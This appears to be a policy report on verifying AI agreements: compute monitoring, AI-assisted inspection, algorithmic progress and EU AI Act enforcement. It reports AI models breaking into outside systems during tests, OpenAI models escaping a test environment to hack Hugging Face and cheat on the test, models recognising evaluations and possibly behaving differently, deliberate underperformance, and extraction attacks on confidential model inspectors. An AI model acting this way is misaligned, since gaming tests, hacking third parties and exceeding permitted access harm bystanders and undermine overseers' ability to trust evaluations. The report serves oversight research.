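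Inspectors could also read the code once, while instruments recorded the power use and network traffic of the approved job. The verifier could then rely on the instruments until the pattern changed, which would be a reason for another visit. A company that often changed its software would need many visits.

Physical access is most useful when it exposes little valuable information. Inspectors can count chips, or check that the connections between groups of chips are slow, without seeing the code. To check a rule about training data or a model's abilities, they need either access to secrets or technology that can examine the secrets for them.

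### Combining the methods

None of these methods is reliable enough alone against a determined government. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters backed by recomputation. The other three are the whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work that could also reveal hidden sites. Each complete layer is supposed to cover all four claims, so that if one fails, another can detect a violation.

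The methods within a layer have to complement one another. Recomputation can confirm that the log is true, but it can't detect work left out of the log. Power meters may show that the chips did more work than the log records, although they can't identify that work. Baker and colleagues put the two methods in the same layer for this reason.

The layers also make one another harder to defeat. A government might evade the on-chip checks by secretly altering a chip's design, but many people at the manufacturer would normally know about the change, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting informants by having employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier, where they could compare their employer's declarations with what they knew. If everyone went and stayed equally long, the employer could not tell who had reported something. A small, loyal team might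 keep a secret from interviewers, but it would still have to evade the sensors and network taps.

If three layers of checks each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. But the failures could be related. A government that controls the data centre, the chip supplier and the police may be able to interfere with several layers at once, so the benefit of combining them is probably smaller.

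### How soon the methods could be ready

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop. The table gives some of their estimates, along with what the two sides would have to trust.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | High | Under 1 year | The operator's records |
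| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year | The inspectors |
| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | The network equipment and inspectors |
| Recognising approved work from its power use and traffic | High | Under 2 years | The sensors, and inspectors who have read the code |
| Partial recomputation | Medium | 1–5 years | A shared data centre |
| Security processors beside AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years | The processor and its enclosure |

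In July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation, but that a state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. They gave no dates. Harack and colleagues, at Oxford, concluded in the same month that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their preferred scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres and a shared facility for confidential checks.

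The estimates differ partly because they rest on different assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assumed that governments strongly wanted an agreement, which makes intrusive inspections plausible. The Oxford group assumed that a treaty might have to cover military and intelligence work without exposing it, and that developers could train large models efficiently across many small sites. Governments willing to open their data centres could therefore start checking simple rules quite soon, while those that insist on secrecy would have to wait for the technology to become reliable.

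Two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimates, recomputation has reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's work on a system that combines network taps with the DiFR method on one rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on servers with H100 chips. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies would benefit from demand for this technology, so the published results will be better evidence than the companies' own optimistic assessments.

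If serious work had begun when the Oxford group published its estimate, the five years would end in mid-2030. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support building tools to deliberately pace automated AI development.

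## Turning monitoring data into findings

Even if all these methods worked, they would produce images, logs and alerts that people would still have to interpret. An agency monitoring many countries would receive this material from hundreds of sites at once and have few people to read it. The US export-control bureau already has too few investigators, and the EU's AI Office has far fewer staff than the companies it oversees. Yet a monitoring agency would need a finding it could defend before accusing a government of cheating.

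### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency has a list of 10,000 buildings that could be AI data centres, and 10 of them are hidden AI data centres. Its image-recognition software flags 95% of the hidden sites (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings (its *false-positive rate*). On average it flags 9.5 hidden sites and about 100 other buildings, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. If inspectors followed up every alarm, governments would soon tire of the visits.

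Most of the software's alarms are false because innocent buildings outnumber hidden sites by 999 to 1. An alarm multiplies the odds that a building is a hidden site by 95 (the 95% sensitivity divided by the 1% false-positive rate), which raises them from 1:999 to about 1:10.5. If the list contained only one hidden site, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real, even with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

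Now suppose the agency also checks records of chip sales, which are just as accurate as the images and have unrelated errors. If it raises an alarm only when both checks flag a building, the odds that an alarm is real go up by another factor of 95, to about 9 to 1, so about 90% of alarms are real. But the agency now misses a hidden site if either check misses it, so it finds 9 of the 10 sites instead of 9.5.

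Electricity records would be a worse second check than sales records. A cryptocurrency mine has cooling equipment and a constant demand for power, so it could cause a false alarm in both the images and the electricity records. The table shows how quickly the benefit of a second check disappears if some of the buildings that cause false alarms in the images also cause them in the second check.

| Checks used | Hidden sites flagged | Innocent buildings flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
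|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Images and an unrelated check | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Images and a check that repeats 20% of their false alarms | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Images and a check that repeats 50% of their false alarms | 9 | 50 | 15% |

The checks can also miss the same sites, because a government that wants to hide a data centre will try to defeat every method it knows about. Software that finds 95% of ordinary data centres may therefore find a much smaller share of hidden ones.

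Evidence that looks independent sometimes has a common origin. A newspaper report and an intelligence tip may come from the same informant. An analyst who has heard that a building is suspicious may also see more in its picture than is there. An agency can reduce that risk by giving the picture to somebody who hasn't heard the tip.

The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to keep its sources separate. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's tools and attributes much of the agency's success to comparing three streams of information: what a government declares, what the agency's own inspectors measure, and everything else, including news reports and information from other governments. The people who supply these streams have different motives, so they are less likely to make the same mistake or tell the same lie.

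This approach worked in North Korea. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the agency, with tips from other states, found that the government had submitted false reports and was probably hiding facilities. In 1992, laboratory analysis of samples from North Korea's nuclear plants did not match its declaration, and American satellite photographs pointed to undeclared waste sites. Anyone forging this evidence would have had to fake both the chemistry and the photographs. North Korea then refused to let inspectors visit the sites.

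### What AI can do for an inspectorate

AI is already useful for an initial sorting of evidence. Pritt and Chern (2020), in *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning*, trained software to sort buildings and other objects in satellite images into 63 types, because there was too much ground for the available analysts to search. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *SolarNet*, used similar methods to map 439 solar farms in China, covering nearly 2,000 square kilometres. Solar farms are easier to find than data centres because panels, unlike chips, are visible from above. But the study shows that software can search a very large country without its government's help.

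AI can also sort documents. Krawec describes a system at the nuclear agency that searches the internet for news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear technology. It adds new items twice a day, labels each by country and facility, and uses AI to rank them by likely relevance. An analyst responsible for a group of countries then confirms or discards the items and corrects the labels, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day.

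Krawec proposes a public database of AI model releases, research papers, patents and hardware shipping data. Independent researchers could build it soon without any government's permission, but its coverage would be uneven because countries with a free press and public permits produce many more documents than secretive ones. An inspectorate that relied on it might therefore learn more about open countries than about the secretive ones it had more reason to suspect.

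Anthropic has run a much larger search. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet. The company had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests that were also online, and in August it found a fourth incident among them.

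Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person working full-time at one transcript a minute would have needed about 77 years to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

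This is impressive, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have had a 6% chance of finding all four. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, and it might share their blind spots. An outside inspectorate would also have to make sure that a company had handed over all its transcripts. The earlier search failed because it had left some transcripts out, which better reading could not have fixed.

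The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has used an automated monitor to look for cheating by models during its tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the results as minimum estimates. An inspectorate would also have to decide how to handle doubtful cases, because a monitor that ignores them raises fewer false alarms but usually misses more violations.

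These systems save the most time when used to choose what an analyst reviews next. If the AI makes a mistake at that stage, the analyst usually loses an hour or misses a lead. A mistake in a formal accusation could end an agreement, so for some time people will probably want to confirm the evidence themselves before making one.

### An AI inspector that reports only a verdict

Some evidence is too secret for the other side's analysts to see at all. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose giving it to an AI system that both sides trust. They work at Google and Google DeepMind, and one of their examples is a regulator that wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, when the company doesn't want to reveal its code. The inspection would work like this:

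1. The regulator and the company agree on a model, the exact question it will answer, and the only answers it may give, "yes" and "no".
2. They put the model in a secure environment and confirm that nobody has changed the model or the question.
3. The company gives the model access to its code and a description of its database.
4. The model answers, both sides see the answer, and the system erases everything else.

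States could use the same arrangement to ask whether a developer's training records include work on a forbidden ability. A zero-knowledge proof suits questions that can be stated exactly in mathematics. An AI model can also interpret messy documents and answer questions that require judgement, but it does not give the two sides a mathematical guarantee that the answer is right.

Both sides would have to trust that the system keeps no memory of what it reads, that it can send out only the agreed answer, and that its model is competent and honest. To illustrate the first two conditions, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to clear its memory.

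*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype for a less hostile setting. The prototype ran three small language models on an Nvidia H100 chip using confidential computing. The models answered questions about documents containing sensitive details, such as names and places, that they were not supposed to reveal. The researchers then asked them questions designed to extract these details.

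The secure hardware kept outsiders from reading the documents, but the models' answers revealed the details. Without further protection, the attacks succeeded 49 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He trained the models to resist the attacks and added another company's model to check each answer and rewrite any that revealed too much. This reduced the success rate to at most 4%, but the models also scored up to about five percentage points lower on general tests.

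That result still leaves a risk if someone can ask repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 50 attempts would have an 87% chance of extracting something. Restricting the answers to "yes" and "no" limits how much each one reveals, but 20 such answers can still distinguish about a million possibilities, so the two sides would also have to limit the number of questions.

Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to judge whether the final versions hinted at a secret, so their measure of leaks would miss any hints that this model cannot recognise. Like other confidential computing, their design also requires everyone to trust the chipmakers.

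The hardest requirement is trust in the inspector's judgement. Each side will want to examine the model beforehand for hidden instructions that favour the other, so both will probably need a copy. But a government with a copy can practise on it in private, perhaps for months, until it finds a way to write its records that makes the model answer "no". The two sides could make this harder by approving several models and choosing one at random on the day of the inspection.

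Even an honest AI inspector might not be competent. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check solutions to a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, and it was right 35% of the time. It did better when it wrote a program to check the solution, and today's models are far more capable. If a question has an exact answer, such as whether the recorded training adds up to more than 10^25 FLOP, an AI inspector could answer it by writing a program that both governments can read.

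A "yes" without reasons is also hard to act on. The accused government has no evidence to rebut, and other governments have only the machine's output to rely on. If the inspector wrongly returned "yes" for 1% of compliant data centres, inspecting 1,000 of them would produce about ten false accusations. The verdict would be safer as grounds for a closer inspection than as proof of a violation.

### Why models are harder to judge than chips

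Two inspectors who count the chips in a room should get the same number. Evidence is comparably firm for nuclear inspectors, who can use the neutrons from a warhead to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent, since researchers who study models' inner workings cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that experts across the field would accept.

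Inspectors therefore have to ask a model questions, give it tasks and see what it does. They first need the right model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 leading systems studied over two years, but the institute can test models before release only if developers provide them. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. A developer could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. To prevent this, MIRI suggests using secure hardware to confirm that the two are the same.

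A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the testers may have used the wrong approach or the model may be hiding the ability. By December 2025, AISI had found that models could deliberately do badly on tests when told to, but it had no evidence of models doing so unprompted, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This lack of evidence offers little reassurance in a dispute between states, because a government that wants to cheat can tell its model to do badly.

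Testing how a model will tend to behave is harder still. If a model passes 1,000 tests chosen at random from its normal work, a statistician can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. For a model used a million times a day, that could still mean 3,000 failures a day. The calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use.

There is now good reason to doubt that assumption. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and may behave no differently if it does. But testers cannot easily tell whether the good behaviour they see is how the model normally behaves.

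Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and found that in 43% of transcripts, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to influence a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed, as a limitation of its safety assessment, that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

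During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they were more aware of being tested.

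Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

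Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should not rely on current evaluations to show how a model tends to behave. A regulator could still reasonably block a model that fails a test, but it would need other evidence before approving one that passes.

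## How the same advances make AI harder to oversee

Satellite searches, chip registers and compute thresholds all rely on powerful AI being physically large. Better computing gives regulators better search software, but it also makes AI harder to oversee. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. They can spread training over distant sites, get more out of a model after training, and publish models for anyone to download. Meanwhile, the world's stock of chips keeps growing. A sceptic can argue from these trends that progress in computing helps AI developers more than it helps the regulators overseeing them.

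*Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay in the Network Law Review, takes this view furthest. It describes AI as too widely distributed for conventional regulation, which assumes that officials can locate what they regulate and control it from outside. But it concedes that any particular AI system in use is easy to locate and target, so the practical issue is how long that will remain true.

### Less compute for the same ability

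A compute threshold assumes that a dangerous ability takes a certain amount of training, but better algorithms and data lower that amount. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* FLOP today will, after *t* years, take

C / r^t

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3), an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, after three years. A threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP would then no longer cover it.

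The true rate is probably higher. As of February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor was between 2 and 50. The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. Its last column uses the cluster of 100 chips that fits in a 12-metre container.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time with 100 chips |
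|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 8 years |
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.5 months |
| 10-fold | 10^22 | 3 days |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^19 | About half an hour |

The estimates are shaky because developers rarely publish how much compute they use and models soon outgrow the benchmarks, so researchers have to fit trends to a few data points. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that pair alone would imply a 240-million-fold improvement. The central estimates that Epoch AI collected mostly fall between 3-fold and 20-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its higher figure from one way of averaging the trends at different levels of ability.

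Developers who are behind can catch up more easily by training a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and used 3% of the compute. Someone must build the stronger model first, so distillation spreads existing abilities more than it creates new ones.

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 after about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. About six months earlier, Grok 4 had scored 147 with perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 86 times as much. That comparison exaggerates the pace of progress because Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its score, and its compute figure is speculative. Still, Kimi K2.5's training compute is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while that of the original GPT-4, which scored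 126, is above it.

### Training across distant sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every batch of data, which requires extremely fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches before the sites combine their changes. The model learns slightly less from each operation, and this inefficiency grows with the number of sites. With eight sites, it is equivalent to losing about a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site for the same result.

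Large companies can already train models well across distant data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can provide. Gemma 4 models that Google trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% with conventional training.

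Volunteers with home computers are much further behind. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 8.6 billion parameters that was trained over the internet in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips. The system was 63% as efficient as a conventional cluster. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU threshold is nearly 400 times higher.

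Each contributor held only one slice of the model, and nobody had all of it, so a regulator could not seize the whole model from one participant. But the company behind the project, Pluralis Research, ran the service that admitted contributors and monitored the training, so a regulator could still approach the company.

Results from training across several sites also vary. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers. It scored 34.7 on a measure of how badly a model predicts text, compared with 28.2 for a model trained at one site. The paper concludes that the method is useful for combining scattered computing time but isn't yet competitive.

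At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the public internet were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest conventional ones, but they had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading models. Epoch AI estimated that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but thought they probably wouldn't do so this decade because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. Training runs over the internet could cross a legal threshold much sooner. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

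The more immediate difficulty for a regulator is that a government or large company could link a few medium-sized sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, since a small site may now be part of a large training run.

### More ability after training

Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before answering, so they use more compute on each question. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a study which found that, on some benchmarks, these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. On two benchmarks of science and mathematics questions, early reasoning models gave about the same gain as a tenfold increase in training compute.

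OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scored 138 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released a little over five months later, scored 150 with perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI put more effort into refining a smaller model after its initial training. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more of the memory and communication speed that agents need. A measure based only on operations per second would miss much of the growth in agent capacity.

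A regulator could also limit inference, but this is harder than limiting training. A training run has a beginning and an end and produces one model, whereas inference goes on all the time in many data centres, and the same model may use a thousand times as much compute on one question as on the next.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model. Producing the attempts is inference. In INTELLECT-2, a project that spread this work over more than 800 machines, inference took four times as much compute as the training itself. An inspector who confirmed that a data centre was running only inference could still be looking at part of a training project.

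### Models anyone can download

A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards and run it in private.

Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, though the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cybersecurity, the gap was 6 to 7 months in October 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

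These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though probably better than any other open model at the time.

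A model that is several months old can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the same attack would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

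Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its model-sharing platform in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The White House's voluntary system for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to the same article.

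### More chips to account for

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. Growth was about sixfold in 2023. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of it, so a regulator that watched only those companies would miss most of the world's AI computing.

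Growth also makes small gaps in the records more serious. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that even careful tracing would leave about 5% of leading AI chips, or a million, unaccounted for. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and the missing share stays the same, the missing part would equal 2.5 million of today's chips after one year and more than 6 million after two. To keep it at one million, investigators would have to cut the missing share to 2% in the first year and 0.8% in the second.

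Growth in the stock of chips multiplies the effect of better algorithms. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls tenfold a year, the number of such models that the world's chips could train rises 25-fold a year.

### How long the largest models stay visible

Supporters of compute governance reply that the most capable models still need the largest clusters, and there is good evidence for this. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than chip sales grew. Epoch AI also says in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that companies able to spread a huge training run over a dozen sites will probably build bigger sites first.

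The chips may also become concentrated in fewer companies, which would make them easier for a regulator to watch. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the rest of the industry would have 40% after two and a half years.

Small projects may also benefit less from better algorithms. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to the Transformer cut the compute needed 6-fold for a tiny training run and 26-fold for one 30 times as large. Even the largest run was far smaller than any commercial one, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at commercial scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that the most important advances have historically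 needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A hidden project with few chips might therefore struggle to invent such methods, though it could copy published ones.

All of this helps a regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models. It helps less with a particular dangerous ability, which becomes cheaper to reproduce once a leading developer has achieved it. A cluster of 10,000 chips, about the largest that could escape outside observation without much disguise, can perform 10^25 operations in a month. If the compute needed for an ability has to fall by a factor of *F* to reach that level, and it falls *r*-fold a year, the time available is

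t = log F / log r

The table gives the results for two starting points, the former US threshold and the rough estimate for Grok 4.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 1 year |

The best current estimate is that a new ability requires large clusters, and so stays visible, for one to two years. That period could be longer if the gains depend on scale, or shorter if developers link several small sites. Kimi K2.5, trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index only about six months after Grok 4's release.

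### Lowering the threshold

Regulators could lower a threshold every year to keep covering the same ability. If the compute needed for that ability fell tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after two. A cluster of 1,000 chips could cross that last threshold in about a month, and from outside it can look like the utility plant of a hospital or hotel. After the first year, then, regulators would need chip tracking or inspections to enforce the threshold against anyone who hid such a cluster.

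Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover Kimi K2.5, but it would also cover more harmless models. One is Meta's small Llama 3.1-8B, which took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 116, ten points below the original GPT-4. Regulators could use the threshold only to decide which models to test, but they would then have to test many more.

A threshold meant to cover only the newest and largest models should rise, because their training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. A regulator that also wanted to keep covering an ability that takes less and less compute to achieve would need a second, lower threshold, which would be much harder to enforce.

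### What a few months' warning is worth

Even if an ability is bound to spread, a regulator that sees it first in a leading company's model can warn everyone else. The gap between closed and open models suggests that the warning would come 4 to 10 months before anyone could download something similar. The lead time could be much shorter if somebody stole the model.

That is enough time to fix known software flaws, restrict access to a dangerous biological material or prepare hospitals for an attack, but not to build a new system of oversight. The Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department a year just to write its final rule. Several of the methods for checking what chips compute need years of development, so governments would have to prepare most of their response before the warning came.

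The time open-weight models take to match frontier models is also getting shorter in cybersecurity, the field where regulators have measured it most carefully. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the smaller gap leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. A regulator could gain the months a developer spends finishing and testing a model by examining it during training instead of waiting for its release, but only if the developer was in a country where the regulator had access.

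## What the European Union can enforce across borders

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and the European Union has no authority over their offices or data centres abroad. But it can decide what companies may sell to its roughly 450 million residents. Through the AI Act, the EU uses that power to obtain information and access from foreign developers.

### How the AI Act binds foreign developers

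As Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Act's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

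A developer that offers a model to Europeans has the same duties under the Act wherever it is based and wherever it trained the model. This makes the Act easier to apply than the American rule on foreign data centres, because officials can usually see which models are on sale in Europe without tracing a data centre's customers. A foreign developer must also normally appoint a representative in the EU, so officials have someone to deal with there.

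Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the AI Act exempts some open models from some of these requirements. The European Commission explains that if a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists several such risks, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

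The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its effect on the European market. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold, so the extra duties for systemic-risk models would apply to it only if the Commission designated it.

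Companies calculate their own training compute and notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, when a model crosses the higher threshold. Officials could check a company's figure for a very large training run against public evidence about data centres. They have no such check at the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, because 100 chips in a shipping container can reach it in a month.

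### What the AI Office can demand

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose and what the company has to provide. The Commission can fine a company for refusing a request or giving a misleading answer, even if it finds nothing else wrong.

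The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets officials request access to a model's source code, its parameters and the servers that run it, along with every level of access that the company gives its own employees. They can set a minimum connection speed, so a company can't technically comply while making the tests impractical. They can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder to prepare for the next test.

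If the AI Office finds a problem, it can require a company to reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability, according to the Act's preamble, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, as the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026) noted. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

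The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The 7% maximum given in *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News, is the Act's limit for prohibited practices, such as AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways.

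Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the end of a violation to impose the fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and the time limit is paused while a case is before the EU's Court of Justice. A company could therefore delay a fine for years but would find it hard to delay it past the time limit.

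### The first cases

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on providers to cooperate voluntarily. In March an official said the larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even the training data summaries the Act already required (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026).

The first test of the new powers came from incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside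 organisations during cybersecurity tests, and the company found a fourth case in August.

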